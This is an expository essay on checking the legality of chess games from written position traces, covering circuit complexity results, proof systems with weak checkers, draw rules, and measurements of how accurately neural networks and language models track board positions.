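Without a fixed s₀, the induction has nowhere to start. Consider a game that opens with d1h5. This is illegal, because White's own pawn on e2 is in the way. But suppose the trace begins with a position that lacks this pawn:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The queen can now travel from d1 to h5, and every later check may pass as well. The trace proves only that the moves are legal from this first position, not that they were legal in the real game. A false first position can also have an ordinary-looking board. For example, if its castling field is a dash, the checker will reject castling moves that were legal in the real game.

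The checker has to compare s₀ with the usual starting position, a fixed string of 56 characters. If the moves also come as a separate list, it has to confirm that the trace contains the same moves, or it may verify a different game.

In Merrill and colleagues' version of the problem, a trace has to begin with the position given in the input. A valid trace shows that the moves are legal from that position, but not that normal play could have reached it.

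### A circuit of constant depth

Excluding the two counters for now, a position takes 265 bits. Each square has 13 possible contents, which fit in four bits, so the board takes 256 bits. The side to move takes one bit and the castling rights take four. The en passant field needs only four because the side to move already determines the rank. A move takes 15 bits, with six for each square and three for the promotion. Checking one move requires reading two positions and the move itself, a total of 545 bits regardless of the game's length.

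Any yes-or-no function of 545 bits has a circuit whose size does not depend on the length of the game. In the worst case, this circuit would be a table with 2^545 rows, but a circuit built from the rules of chess is far smaller. For instance, a single AND gate can test whether all the squares between a rook and its destination are empty.

The counters need separate treatment only because they can grow. Walker and Lyons give each counter two bytes, enough for numbers up to 65,535. That covers real chess, where the longest possible game has 17,697 plies. But if draws are left out, a game can be any length, and the counters need about log k bits.

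A shallow circuit can still easily add one to such a number. In binary, a bit changes if all the bits to its right are 1, as when 0111 becomes 1000. One AND gate for each bit can test this, so the circuit need not carry digits from right to left one at a time. Addition in general is in AC0, according to Wikipedia's article on the class.

The full circuit has one copy of the one-step check for each ply, plus a comparison of s₀ with the starting position. A final AND gate accepts if all these checks pass. The copies run in parallel, so a longer game makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The number of gates grows almost in proportion to the number of plies, and the circuit is in AC0.

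FEN lines vary in length, so a given position does not always begin at the same character in a text file. The construction still works because the variation is small enough for an AC0 circuit to check every possible layout of two neighbouring lines in parallel.

The check also stays in AC0 on a board with n files and n ranks, although each one-step check grows with the board. Testing whether a line is clear takes an AND over more squares, and testing whether the king is under attack takes an OR over more possible attackers, but neither needs a deeper circuit. Checking a bare list of moves remains hard on such boards, even with the draw rules in force.

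### The saving is in depth

With draws left out, checking a bare list of moves is not in AC0, nor is it in TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. Checking a trace is in AC0. The written positions therefore reduce the circuit depth a checker needs from logarithmic to constant.

In the shuffling games, a checker given a bare list of moves has to follow the rook through every swap to judge the last ply, a8b7. In a trace, the position before a8b7 begins with `rqqqq3` if the rook is on a8 and with something like `qqrqq3` if it is not, so the checker only has to read one letter to judge that ply. If that letter is wrong, an earlier check fails.

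Writing out the positions does not reduce the total work. A replay program tests each move for legality and updates the board. A trace checker does the same for every ply and also compares the result with the written position. It also has more to read, because the positions add roughly 5,000 characters to the 400 or so in the bare move list of an 80-ply game. A program that works through the game one ply at a time is therefore fastest when it ignores the written positions and replays the moves. The written positions help only a checker that can do many operations at once but few in sequence.

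Writing the positions is still sequential work. If a TC0 circuit could write a valid trace for every legal game, combining it with the AC0 checker would give a TC0 circuit that checks bare move lists. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no TC0 circuit can write the traces. An ordinary chess program can write them in time proportional to the length of the game, and the limit does not apply to a language model that writes the positions one token at a time.

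For a transformer that checks the game in one pass, the trace removes the obstacle in the hardness result. A particular trained model may still not have learned the one-step check, or may not apply it correctly to all 80 plies.

### The table in the Cook–Levin theorem

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin used the same idea in the early 1970s to show that satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and a choice that does so is the certificate.

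Their proof begins with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The machine's run can be written as a table in which each row records the tape, the machine's internal state and its place on the tape at one moment. The table describes an accepting run if the top row is the correct start, each row follows from the one above, and the last row contains an accepting state. Each cell depends only on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours, so a small formula can check it. Joining these formulas with AND gives one large formula that is satisfiable if and only if the machine has an accepting run.

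A chess trace is a table of this sort, with a position in each row. The main difference in layout is that a square can depend on distant squares in the row above. To test the move f1b5, a checker has to confirm that e2, d3 and c4 are empty, and a king's safety can depend on a rook at the far edge of the board. Since the board has only 64 squares, the test still has a fixed size.

Chess traces are much easier to produce than most NP certificates, because each move of the game completely determines the next row. An NP machine can guess, so one input may have many accepting runs or none, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

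The two problems also differ when the answer is "no". A shortened trace can prove that a game is illegal, but nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This is equivalent to asking whether all tautologies, the formulas that are true for every choice of values, have short proofs. *Small Depth Proof Systems* (Krebs, Limaye and colleagues, 2013) recalls that tautologies have short, efficiently checkable proofs if and only if NP is closed under swapping "yes" and "no" answers.

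### Proof systems with very weak checkers

Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2013) study how weak a checker can be if someone else supplies the working, in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*. They define a proof system as a circuit that takes a proof as input and outputs the statement it proves. The output must be true whatever the input, and the circuit must be able to output every true statement. A trace checker, which accepts or rejects, is easy to turn into such a circuit. The circuit outputs the trace's moves if the trace is valid, and otherwise outputs the moves of a fixed legal game of the same length.

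In this framework, every problem in NP has a proof system in AC0. Beyersdorff and colleagues call this result folklore and sketch a proof using the Cook–Levin table. The proof of a statement is the full sequence of the machine's configurations. The circuit compares each configuration with the next, and only about three symbols near the machine's head can differ. They extend the result to every computable problem, provided the circuit can grow with the length of the written run. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check any computation, not just a chess game, once every step is written out, though the record may be extremely long.

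AC0 circuits can thus check proofs for all of NP even though they cannot compute parity, as Krebs and colleagues point out. The proof supplies the intermediate results that the circuit could not compute.

Beyersdorff and colleagues then ask whether an even weaker class, NC0, is enough. An NC0 circuit has constant depth and gates with a limited number of inputs, so each output bit depends on at most a fixed number of input bits. An NC0 circuit that only accepts or rejects cannot check a long trace, because its single output bit cannot depend on most of the plies. A proof system, however, has many output bits and can repair a faulty proof locally instead of rejecting it.

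This works for the puzzle with five balls and cups. The proof is a list of arrangements that begins and ends with every ball in its original cup, and the circuit outputs the rearrangement that leads from each arrangement to the next. Together, these rearrangements always return every ball to its original cup, whatever the arrangements in between. Conversely, the circuit can output any list of rearrangements that does this, if the proof gives the arrangements the list actually produces. Each output depends on only two neighbouring arrangements, so the circuit is in NC0, even though the problem is one of the hardest in NC1.

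The same repair does not work for chess, because there is usually no legal move between two arbitrary positions. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove that NC0 proof systems fail even for a very simple set, the strings that contain a single 1. Their counting argument applies to chess through promotions. A game has 16 pawns and so at most 16 promotions, but if draws are left out, a promotion can come at almost any ply.

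Suppose that each ply of a k-ply output game depends on at most c bits of the proof. Some legal game has a promotion at ply 500, so some setting of the c bits behind that ply produces a promotion there, whatever the other bits are. At least one proof in 2^c has that setting. The same holds for nearly every other ply, so the average proof produces at least about k/2^c promotions. A game has only 16 pawns and so at most 16 promotions, which means c must grow at least as fast as log k. In an NC0 circuit c is constant, so no NC0 circuit can be a proof system for legal chess games of every length.

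A little more than NC0 is enough. Krebs and colleagues show that every problem a finite automaton can solve has a proof system whose depth grows only as log log n when gates have two inputs, and bare move lists are such a problem. Equivalently, the depth can stay constant if each gate may read a number of inputs bounded by a power of log n. For chess, their proof would supply the positions at the two ends of the whole game, of each half, of each quarter, and so on down to single plies. For each ply, the circuit reads the entries for the stretches that contain it. If the entries fit together, it copies the move from the proof. If they stop fitting at some level, it fills the last consistent stretch with a fixed series of legal moves between that stretch's end positions. The promotion argument implies that some growth of this order is unavoidable, so the construction is optimal for chess up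 to a constant factor.

Weak checkers can verify much more when they exchange messages with a prover. Goldwasser, Gutfreund, Healy, Kaufman and Rothblum studied such checkers in *Verifying and Decoding in Constant Depth* (2007). *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) summarises their main result, that NC0 checkers can verify every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Rothblum's *Delegating computation reliably* (2009) presents a general method for reducing the checker's depth in an interactive proof to a constant.

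These checkers use random questions, so they may accept a false claim with some small probability, whereas the full check of a trace never does. Like the trace checker, they save parallel time. The checker in the 2007 result runs in constant parallel time but may still use polynomially many processors.

*Delegating Computation* is also about saving work. For problems that circuits of modest depth can solve, its interactive checker runs in time close to the length of the input, even if the original computation took far longer. This would help little with a single chess game, because replay already takes time proportional to the number of moves, and any checker that must be certain of its verdict has to read all of them.

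## How much has to be written down

Most of the text in a trace repeats the previous position. Adding one letter per ply to a move list is enough to reduce the check to constant depth, but a checker that reads only two neighbouring entries at a time still needs nearly all the information in a FEN position.

### A final position alone

Under FIDE's definition, a position is legal if it can be reached by legal moves. If only the final position of a game is given, the obvious way to prove it legal is to produce a game that leads to it.

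Without a game to check, deciding whether a position is reachable from a starting position can be extremely hard. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that on boards with n files and n ranks this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and as hard as any other problem there. It is in PSPACE because a machine can guess a game move by move while storing only the current position.

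The hardness proof encodes a puzzle called Subway Shuffle. Coloured tokens sit on the vertices of a graph, with one vertex empty. A token may move into the empty vertex along an edge of its own colour, in the direction of the edge, and the move reverses that direction. The question is whether any token can ever cross one particular edge.

The proof works backwards through a chess game. An "unmove" takes back a move that could have led to the position, so a pawn can retreat and a captured piece can reappear. Lines of bishops, each with room to go back one square, represent the edges of the graph, and walls of pieces with no possible unmove enclose them. If the puzzle has a solution, a knight can move into a gap in the wall. This unlocks the structure, and all the pieces can return to a starting position. Otherwise, the structure stays locked however many moves are taken back, so no game can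 have led to the position.

On these boards, a game that reaches the position may be too long to write down, which makes it useless as a certificate. Brunner and colleagues cite Yaroslav Shitov's example of two legal positions that are exponentially many moves apart.

The ordinary board has only finitely many positions, but there too, many positions that look legal can't be reached. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes an estimate based on 2 million random positions, drawn from a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 that includes every legal one. Of these, 190,447 seemed possibly legal, but about four in ten of those turned out to be impossible, leaving 112,754 that were reachable. For each position, Tromp and other contributors, notably Peter Österlund with the chess program Texel, looked for either a game that reaches it or a proof that none exists. According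 to a forum thread on the same project, *On the number of chess positions*, a sample of 100 million would take the software an estimated 100 days or so on a 24-core computer, and about 6,500 positions would still need analysis by hand.

A reachable final position shows only that some legal game ends there, not necessarily the one in question. Adding the final position to a bare move list doesn't make the list easier to check. In the shuffling games, the four queens look alike, so the final positions differ only in which of five squares holds the rook. A shallow circuit that could check a claimed final position could be used to test all five at once and so solve the permutation puzzle, as with the balls and cups.

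### One letter for each move

A more useful addition is the kind of piece that makes each move. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses records of this kind in some of its experiments on training language models. The Ruy Lopez becomes `Pe2e4 Pe7e5 Ng1f3 Nb8c6 Bf1b5`, with P for a pawn. FIDE's Laws accept this format on scoresheets as a longer form of the usual notation, except that pawn moves have no letter. There are six kinds of piece, so a letter adds less than three bits, compared with 265 for a position without its counters.

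These letters allow a checker to work out the board before any ply without following the game from the start. To find out what stands on a square, the checker looks for the latest earlier ply that touched it:

- If that ply arrived on the square, its letter gives the kind of piece, and its number gives the colour, since White plays the odd-numbered plies.
- If that ply left the square, the square is empty.
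- If no ply has touched the square, it holds whatever it held at the start.

A circuit can find the last earlier ply that touched each square, for all squares and all plies at once. For each square and each pair of plies, one AND gate tests whether the earlier ply touched the square and no ply between the two did. For a given square and later ply, at most one earlier ply passes, and OR gates pass on its result. An 80-ply game has 3,160 pairs of plies, so with 64 squares the circuit needs about 200,000 of these AND gates. This circuit and the one for a trace both have constant depth, but the number of these AND gates grows quadratically with the game's length, whereas the circuit for a trace grows almost in proportion to the length.

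The checker then tests each ply against the board it has worked out. The letter must match the piece on the departure square, and the move must be legal. A false letter cannot pass, because all the letters before the first false one are true, so the checker has the real board for that ply and the letter does not match it. The letters are therefore a certificate, by the same induction as for a trace.

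In the shuffling games, the last ply, a8b7, is legal for a queen but not for a rook. If the rook is on a8, a dishonest writer could put `Qa8b7`. The ply that brought the rook to a8 would then also need the letter Q, as would each of the rook's earlier moves, back to its first, where the Q contradicts the starting position. If the checker had only a bare move list, it would have to trace the piece back through all its moves. The letters let it check each ply by looking back only one move of that piece, and it can check every ply at the same time.

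Some of the three special moves change squares that the text of the move does not include. `Ke1g1` can only be castling, so it changes f1 and h1 as well as e1 and g1. To confirm that White still has the right to castle, the checker uses one more gate with many inputs to check that no earlier ply left or reached e1 or h1. It can test whether Black attacks e1, f1 or g1 on the board it has worked out.

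En passant also changes a square that the written move doesn't name. In FIDE's sample game, `Pe5d6` removes the pawn on d5. The checker can recognise the capture from the previous ply, `Pd7d5`. A pawn can jump over d6 only if d6 is empty, so a pawn that moves from e5 to d6 on the next ply must be capturing en passant. The checker therefore needs only a ply and the one before it to list the squares that the ply changes.

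Promotion is simpler. The move `Pe7e8q` puts a queen on e8, so the checker reads the new occupant of e8 from the last letter instead of the first. Later moves by this piece begin with Q.

Merrill and colleagues remark in a footnote that chess positions may be easier to track from standard notation than from source and target squares. The argument above confirms this for FIDE's long form but doesn't cover the usual short form, in which `Nf3` gives the piece and its destination but not the square it came from. If White has knights on g1 and d2, and a black bishop on b4 pins the d2 knight to the king on e1, only the g1 knight can go to f3, so the scoresheet reads `Nf3`. A checker has to detect the pin before it can tell which of the two squares is now empty, and the pin depends on earlier moves by several pieces.

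The check of a piece-letter record is shallow, but it may need to read every ply before the move being checked. Suppose ply 79 is `Ra1b1` and no earlier ply has touched a1. To confirm that the rook is still there, the checker has to look at all 78 earlier plies, since any of them could have moved or captured it. A gate with 78 inputs can do this in one step, but a test that reads only a fixed number of plies could miss a move or capture of the rook. The letters are therefore little help to a checker that can see only an excerpt from the record.

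### Only the squares that changed

A record could instead list the new contents of every square that a ply changes. An ordinary move changes two squares, an en passant capture three, and castling four. In the Ruy Lopez, the entry for f1b5 would list f1 as empty and b5 as holding a white bishop.

Such a list includes the kind of piece that moved, so a shallow checker can use it the same way it uses the letters. The list even makes the special moves easier to check, because the extra squares are now in the text.

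A local check still fails. The move f1b5 is legal only if e2, d3 and c4 are empty. The pawn left e2 four plies earlier. D3 and c4 have been empty since the start, so no entry in the record contains either square. In a longer game, the pawn might have left e2 fifty plies before the bishop moved. King safety raises the same difficulty, since a rook that pins a knight may not have moved for most of the game.

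Writing out the full position after every move mostly repeats the previous position, since an ordinary move changes only two of the 64 squares. The repetition adds no information to the record as a whole, but it puts the information needed to check each move beside that move, so a checker doesn't have to reconstruct it from earlier moves.

The table in the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem uses the same kind of copying. A Turing machine may return to a cell thousands of steps after writing to it, but the checker never has to search earlier rows for the symbol, because every row repeats the whole tape.

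### A position every few plies

Another way to save space is to write full positions less often. If a record has a position after every g plies, the check splits into stretches of g plies between written positions. A checker can work on all the stretches at once, but it has to work out the missing positions within each stretch itself.

If the gap between written positions is small and fixed, the checker can replay the moves in each gap. With a gap of ten, an 80-ply game needs eight positions, or about 500 characters. The checker carries out ten steps in sequence, however long the game is. The check is still local, since each test reads ten moves and two positions.

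Under FIDE's Laws, if players discover during a game that one of them has completed an illegal move, they go back to the position just before it. If nobody can determine that position, the game continues from the last identifiable position before the irregularity. A record with a position every ten plies allows a similar fallback. If a ten-ply stretch fails and all the earlier ones pass, the position at its start is still sound, and the fault lies within those ten plies or in the position at their end.

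Results in automata theory show that a checker can manage with less written information if it reads more of the text at a time. For any language that a finite automaton can recognise, a classical result often credited to Y. Medvedev shows that a checker need only look at two neighbouring symbols at a time if the text includes the automaton's state at every symbol. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro (2011), in *From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages*, prove that one extra bit per symbol is enough if the checker looks at more symbols at a time. Their method divides the text into blocks and writes the state at the start of each block in binary, one bit per symbol. Every code ends in two zeros, which appear together nowhere else in it, so the checker can tell where one code stops and the next begins.

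The window has to cover two blocks, and its width grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Crespi Reghizzi and San Pietro calculate a width of 392 symbols for an automaton with 10^40 states. If the number of states in chess is about equal to Tromp's estimate of the number of legal positions, their formula gives a width of roughly 436 plies. Nearly all real games are shorter than that, so the window would usually hold the whole record, and each test would amount to replaying a full game.

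### Gaps that grow with the game

The gap can also grow with the length of the game. Whether the check stays shallow then depends on how fast it grows.

For a game of k plies, a gap of log₂ k is about six when k is 80 and ten when k is 1,000. A circuit can try, in parallel, every way of filling in the missing positions and apply the one-step checks to each attempt. If any attempt passes, the stretch is legal. Leaving the counters aside, each missing position has at most 2^265 candidates, so log₂ k missing positions have at most (2^265)^(log₂ k) = k^265 combinations. This number is polynomial in k, so the circuit has polynomial size, and its depth is constant.

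For a gap of (log₂ k)² plies, the circuit tries all possible positions at intervals of log₂ k plies and fills in each shorter gap as before. Each further power of the logarithm adds a fixed number of layers, so the check stays in AC0 for any fixed power.

These circuits are purely theoretical, since k^265 is about 10^504 for an 80-ply game. A checker that replays each stretch would get the same answer in six or seven steps, but its depth would grow slowly with the length of the game, so it would not count as shallow.

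AC0 circuits cannot check the game if the gaps between written positions grow faster than every power of the logarithm. This again follows from parity, because a single gap can contain all the rook's switches between a8 and b8 that encode it. Two copies of the checker, one for each square where the rook could end up, would then compute the parity.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, proved that constant-depth circuits for parity need more than polynomially many gates. Finding the largest possible gap requires a sharper bound. At depth d, a circuit for the parity of g bits must have size exponential in about g^(1/(d−1)), a bound that Allender and Koucký (2009), in *Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility*, cite as nearly optimal. If g grows faster than every power of log k, this size eventually exceeds every polynomial in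 k at any fixed depth.

TC0 circuits can compute parity, so they may be able to handle larger gaps. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot handle a gap equal to a fixed positive power of the game's length, such as √k for a game of k plies. Any shuffling game of n plies can be padded with waiting moves to about n² plies. The gap is then about n, so the whole shuffle fits between two written positions. The position before the shuffle is known, and there are five candidates for the position after it, one for each square where the rook could be. For each candidate, a shallow circuit can write out all the later positions, because only waiting moves follow. It then runs the supposed checker on all five records, and the one that passes has the rook on the correct square. The padded game is only polynomially longer than the original, so a TC0 checker for gaps of √k would solve the permutation puzzle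 in TC0. The same argument works for smaller powers, with more padding.

The same conclusion follows from a property of many NC1 problems that Allender and Koucký call strong downward self-reducibility. A shallow circuit can solve a long instance of such a problem if it can call on solutions to much shorter ones. For example, a list of a million permutations splits into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Copies of a circuit that composes 1,000 permutations can handle all the blocks at once, and another copy can then compose the 1,000 results. The shorter problem is therefore about as hard as the longer one.

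Some gaps grow faster than any power of log k but more slowly than any fixed power of k, so they fall between these cases. AC0 circuits cannot check records with such gaps, but these arguments do not show whether TC0 circuits can.

### The size of each record

A bare list of 80 plies takes about 400 characters, including spaces. The additions compare as follows:

| Added to the bare list | Extra characters | Shallow check | Local check |
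|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | 60 | Not in TC0 unless TC0 = NC1 | No |
| Piece letter for every ply | 80 | In AC0 | No |
| Changed squares for every ply | 500 | In AC0 | No |
| Position every ten plies | 500 | In AC0 | Yes, ten plies at a time |
| Position every ply | 5,000 | In AC0 | Yes, one ply at a time |

The figure for changed squares assumes three characters per square, two for its name and one for its contents. An ordinary ply changes two squares, so it takes six characters. Special moves and promotions make little difference to the total.

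A full trace has about 5,400 characters, 13 or 14 times as many as the bare list. In bits, without the counters, the ratio is closer to 19. For a language model, the ratio depends on how the text splits into tokens. In the encoding Walker and Lyons use, an 80-ply game has 80 move tokens and 6,000 labels for the positions after each move.

The amount of text is still modest in absolute terms. According to *The longest possible chess game*, the longest game that FIDE's draw rules allow could take more than six days to play at the standard time control. Its trace would be about a million characters long, roughly the length of two novels.

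A writer could shorten the trace without losing the local check, but only a little, because the board takes up most of each line. The writer could omit the side to move, which follows from the ply number, and the two counters, which do not affect legality if the check ignores draws. The moves are also unnecessary, because two successive positions determine the move between them. For example, if f1 has lost a bishop and b5 has gained one, the move was f1b5. The checker can work out each move from the positions and compare it with the list under examination. The castling and en passant fields have to stay, because the board alone does not show which of these rights remain.

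### Repeated positions

Under FIDE's Laws, a player may claim a draw when the same position is about to appear, or has just appeared, for at least the third time. The claim is optional, so the game can legally continue. The game ends at the fifth appearance, so a record with further moves is illegal even if each move is legal in its own position.

The one-step checks cannot detect fivefold repetition, but a trace contains all the information a checker needs. The trace of an 80-ply game has 81 positions, and so 3,240 pairs. A circuit can compare all the pairs at once, then test whether any of the about 26 million sets of five positions contains five identical ones. The number of sets grows with the fifth power of the game's length, so the check remains in AC0. A TC0 circuit needs far fewer gates because it can count the matches for each position directly.

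Unlike the one-step check, these comparisons can involve positions that are far apart. No position can return after a capture or a pawn move, so the 75-move rule limits the distance to 150 plies. A checker that enforces both rules can therefore compare each position with only the 150 before it. Without the 75-move rule, no fixed number of earlier positions is enough.

The checker also needs a rule for when two positions count as the same. FIDE treats two positions as the same if the same player is to move, the same kinds of piece stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. The checker must ignore the two move counters, or no position would ever repeat. The castling field has to match, so a position counts as new if a king has lost the right to castle by moving away and back.

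The en passant field can make a checker that compares positions as text treat identical positions as different. Suppose White opens with e2e4 and both players then move a knight out and back, with g8f6 g1f3 f6g8 f3g1. Under FIDE's rule, the position after ply 5 is the same as the position after ply 1, because Black had no pawn that could capture en passant. But under Edwards's FEN standard, the field contains `e3` after ply 1 and a dash after ply 5.

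If the knights continue in this way, the position appears for the fifth time after ply 17, and the game is over. The checker that did not count the first appearance has counted only four. It first detects a fifth appearance after ply 18, when the position following g8f6 comes up for the fifth time, so it wrongly accepts that ply. To avoid this, a checker should test whether an en passant capture is possible. The programming library python-chess stores the potential en passant square and provides a separate test of whether a legal capture exists.

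### Positions in which nobody can win

Another draw rule is much harder to check in general. Under FIDE's Laws, a game ends at once in a dead position, where neither player could checkmate the other by any series of legal moves, as when only the two kings remain. To apply this rule, a checker has to consider every way the game could continue, as well as the moves already played.

Brunner and colleagues prove that this question, too, is PSPACE-complete on enlarged boards. Their proof again uses the puzzle Subway Shuffle, but with ordinary forward moves. White's moves simulate the puzzle while Black moves a trapped bishop back and forth, and White can give mate only if the puzzle has a solution. A written position is therefore not enough for a shallow checker to apply the full Laws on such boards. If there were an efficient method for recognising dead positions on them, P would equal PSPACE.

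If the game ends in checkmate, its record already shows that none of the earlier positions was dead. If it ends another way, the writer can add a trace from the position before the last ply to any checkmate, however badly both sides have to play. The one-step checks also cover these extra plies. The addition is usually short on an ordinary board, but on enlarged boards some additions must be longer than any polynomial in the size of the board, unless NP equals PSPACE.

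## How accurately language models track and write positions

A valid trace proves that a game is legal, but a single wrong position makes a trace fail. A chess program writes traces without mistakes, whereas a language model sometimes puts a piece on the wrong square. How often a model does this depends partly on whether it works out each position from the moves alone or updates a position already in the text.

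### Why writing the positions helps

A transformer runs a new pass for each token it writes, so a longer text gives it more sequential steps. To write the position after ply 60, it needs only the position after ply 59 and the next move, both already in the text. A constant-depth circuit can compute the new position from them.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main theoretical results. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that intermediate steps let transformers solve problems they cannot solve in a single pass. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the input length. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can carry out every polynomial-time computation. Li and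 colleagues proved similar results that year for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, and related the length of the written reasoning to circuit size.

If draws are ignored, chess on the ordinary board is a finite automaton, and writing the position after every move adds only about 60 characters per ply. A transformer cannot track every game in a single pass unless TC0 equals NC1, but it can if it writes out the positions as it goes. Small networks trained by He and colleagues showed the same difference when tracking permutations.

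These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or how often a trained model will make a mistake.

### Writing during the input or after it

Zubić and colleagues study state-space models, which have a fixed amount of memory, and ask whether it matters when the model writes. They compare what they call post-input reasoning, where the model reads the whole input before writing anything, with input-interleaved reasoning, where it can write between pieces of input.

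Zubić and colleagues study a problem in which a model is given a number and a series of lookup tables. The model must look up the number in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on to the end. They prove that a model with L layers can follow L + 3 tables only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³, where N is the number of entries in each table, d is the number of values each layer keeps in memory, and p is the number of bits per value.

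Post-input reasoning does not remove this bound, because the model can then use only what it has kept in memory from the tables. With interleaved reasoning, a single layer with about log N bits of memory is enough. The model writes down its current result and reads it back before the next table, so it can pick out the right entry and ignore the others.

A trace has the interleaved form because each position directly follows its move. The model's reasoning is interleaved with its input if the moves arrive one at a time, as in a live game. If the model receives the complete move list before writing the trace, all its reasoning comes after the input.

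Zubić and colleagues note that the distinction matters less for transformers, because attention can go back to any earlier token. A transformer writing the position after ply 60 can still read the sixtieth move. A state-space model has to hold the remaining moves in memory. At 15 bits per move, 80 plies take 1,200 bits, which should fit in the memory of a model of practical size, but a long enough list will exceed any fixed memory. A state-space model should therefore receive each move only after it has written the previous position.

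### Tracking human and random games

Chess-World-Model is the largest test of tracking positions from moves alone. Walker and Lyons trained networks on about 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network reads the moves and, after each one, outputs the whole position as 75 labels. It receives no written positions, not even its own earlier outputs, so it must track the position internally. A position counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

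Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. The networks had between 3 million and 43 million parameters, which is tiny for language models. They were tested on three sets of 10,000 games. The first set contained human games from a later month than the training data. The second contained games of randomly chosen legal moves, which averaged 328 plies, compared with 69 for the human games. The third contained the random games cut to the lengths of the human ones.

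These are the results for the largest version of each network:

| Network | Human games: exact positions | Human games: no errors | Random games, same length: exact positions | Random games, same length: no errors | Longer random games: exact positions | Longer random games: no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 99.61% | 97.38% | 76.62% | 72.93% | 4.87% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 98.97% | 96.60% | 73.59% | 73.46% | 4.36% |
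| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.76% | 99.03% | 89.38% | 81.13% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 99.60% | 98.71% | 82.07% | 61.19% | 5.71% |

With only six layers, the transformer tracked 99.6% of human games from start to finish without an error. This supports the idea that ordinary games are much easier than the worst case. Memorised openings explain little of the result. About 83% of the move sequences leading to test positions did not appear in the training data, and the four networks still got between 99.93% and 99.98% of those positions exactly right.

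Size strongly affects accuracy in the smallest networks. With one layer and about 3 million parameters, the transformer got 27% of positions in human games right, and Mamba-3 got 52%. With two layers and about 8 million parameters, the transformer reached 74% and Gated DeltaNet 99%. In larger networks, these differences nearly disappear in tests on human games but remain in tests on random games. Pieces in human games tend to stand on familiar squares, so a network that has lost track of a piece can often guess its position correctly. Such guesses are less reliable in random games.

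### Errors in longer games

In the longer random games, accuracy fell steadily and then sharply. The transformer got 99.99% of positions entirely right in the first 20 plies, 90% between plies 80 and 100, 73% between plies 240 and 260, and 0.04% between plies 400 and 420. Between plies 500 and 520, none of the four networks got a whole position right. The transformer still got about 93% of the labels right in that range, so a typical position had about five errors among its 75 labels.

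Many of these errors are in the two move counters. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest score on the longer random games, at 61.19%, but it got the rest of the position right 87.43% of the time. It got the counters right only 65.92% of the time, probably in large part because human games seldom last hundreds of moves, so the network was trained on few high move numbers. If the counters are ignored, Mamba-3 has the highest score at 92.01%, Gated DeltaNet is second, and the transformer is last at 81.10%.

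A legality check that ignores draws does not need the counters, so leaving them out of the trace would shorten it and remove a common source of error.

Every game in the test is legal, so the results do not show what a network would output after an illegal move. The test's human and random games also do not resemble the games with four shuffled queens that make tracking hard in theory. Walker and Lyons suggest that move sequences chosen to cause errors could reveal further weaknesses.

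### General-purpose language models

Walker and Lyons's networks only track chess positions, whereas general-purpose language models learn chess as a small part of their training and have to write a position as text.

Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (May 2025) tests whether a model can read a game and write the exact final position in FEN. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) cites the benchmark as evidence that models fail to reconstruct positions over long games.

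In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly performance declines as games get longer. They took 10,000 games from Lichess, cut them to between 5 and 50 moves, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o convert each one to FEN. Their score estimates how often a random sequence of four legal plies from the written position is also legal from the true one. The score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest.

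They chose this score because counting matching squares can be misleading. A board that lacks only a king agrees with the true board on 63 of 64 squares, or 98%, but is useless for deciding which moves are legal. A wrong position can still score well, because a small error in a quiet corner of the board may affect few continuations, so the score is not the share of positions that are exactly right.

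GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models do better, at least over short stretches. Three tasks in Wen and colleagues' benchmark give a model a FEN position from the middle of a real game and a list of further moves, which is 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 plies long. The model has to write the exact position at the end. These tasks have 100 questions each and belong to a category of 1,100 questions about the basic rules. GPT-5 scored 97% on the whole category when it could reason in writing.

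That score means GPT-5 made at most 38 mistakes in the whole category. Even if all of them were in the three tracking tasks, it would have answered about 87% of those 300 questions correctly. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5 wrote an average of 9,142 tokens per question and scored 79.3% with reasoning, compared with 1,236 tokens and 44.0% without it.

### Updating a written position

A 2021 study by Toshniwal and colleagues suggested that information about the position helps language models predict legal moves. They trained transformers on move lists with and without piece letters. Models trained on enough games learned to predict legal moves from the moves alone, but the piece letters helped significantly when there were fewer games.

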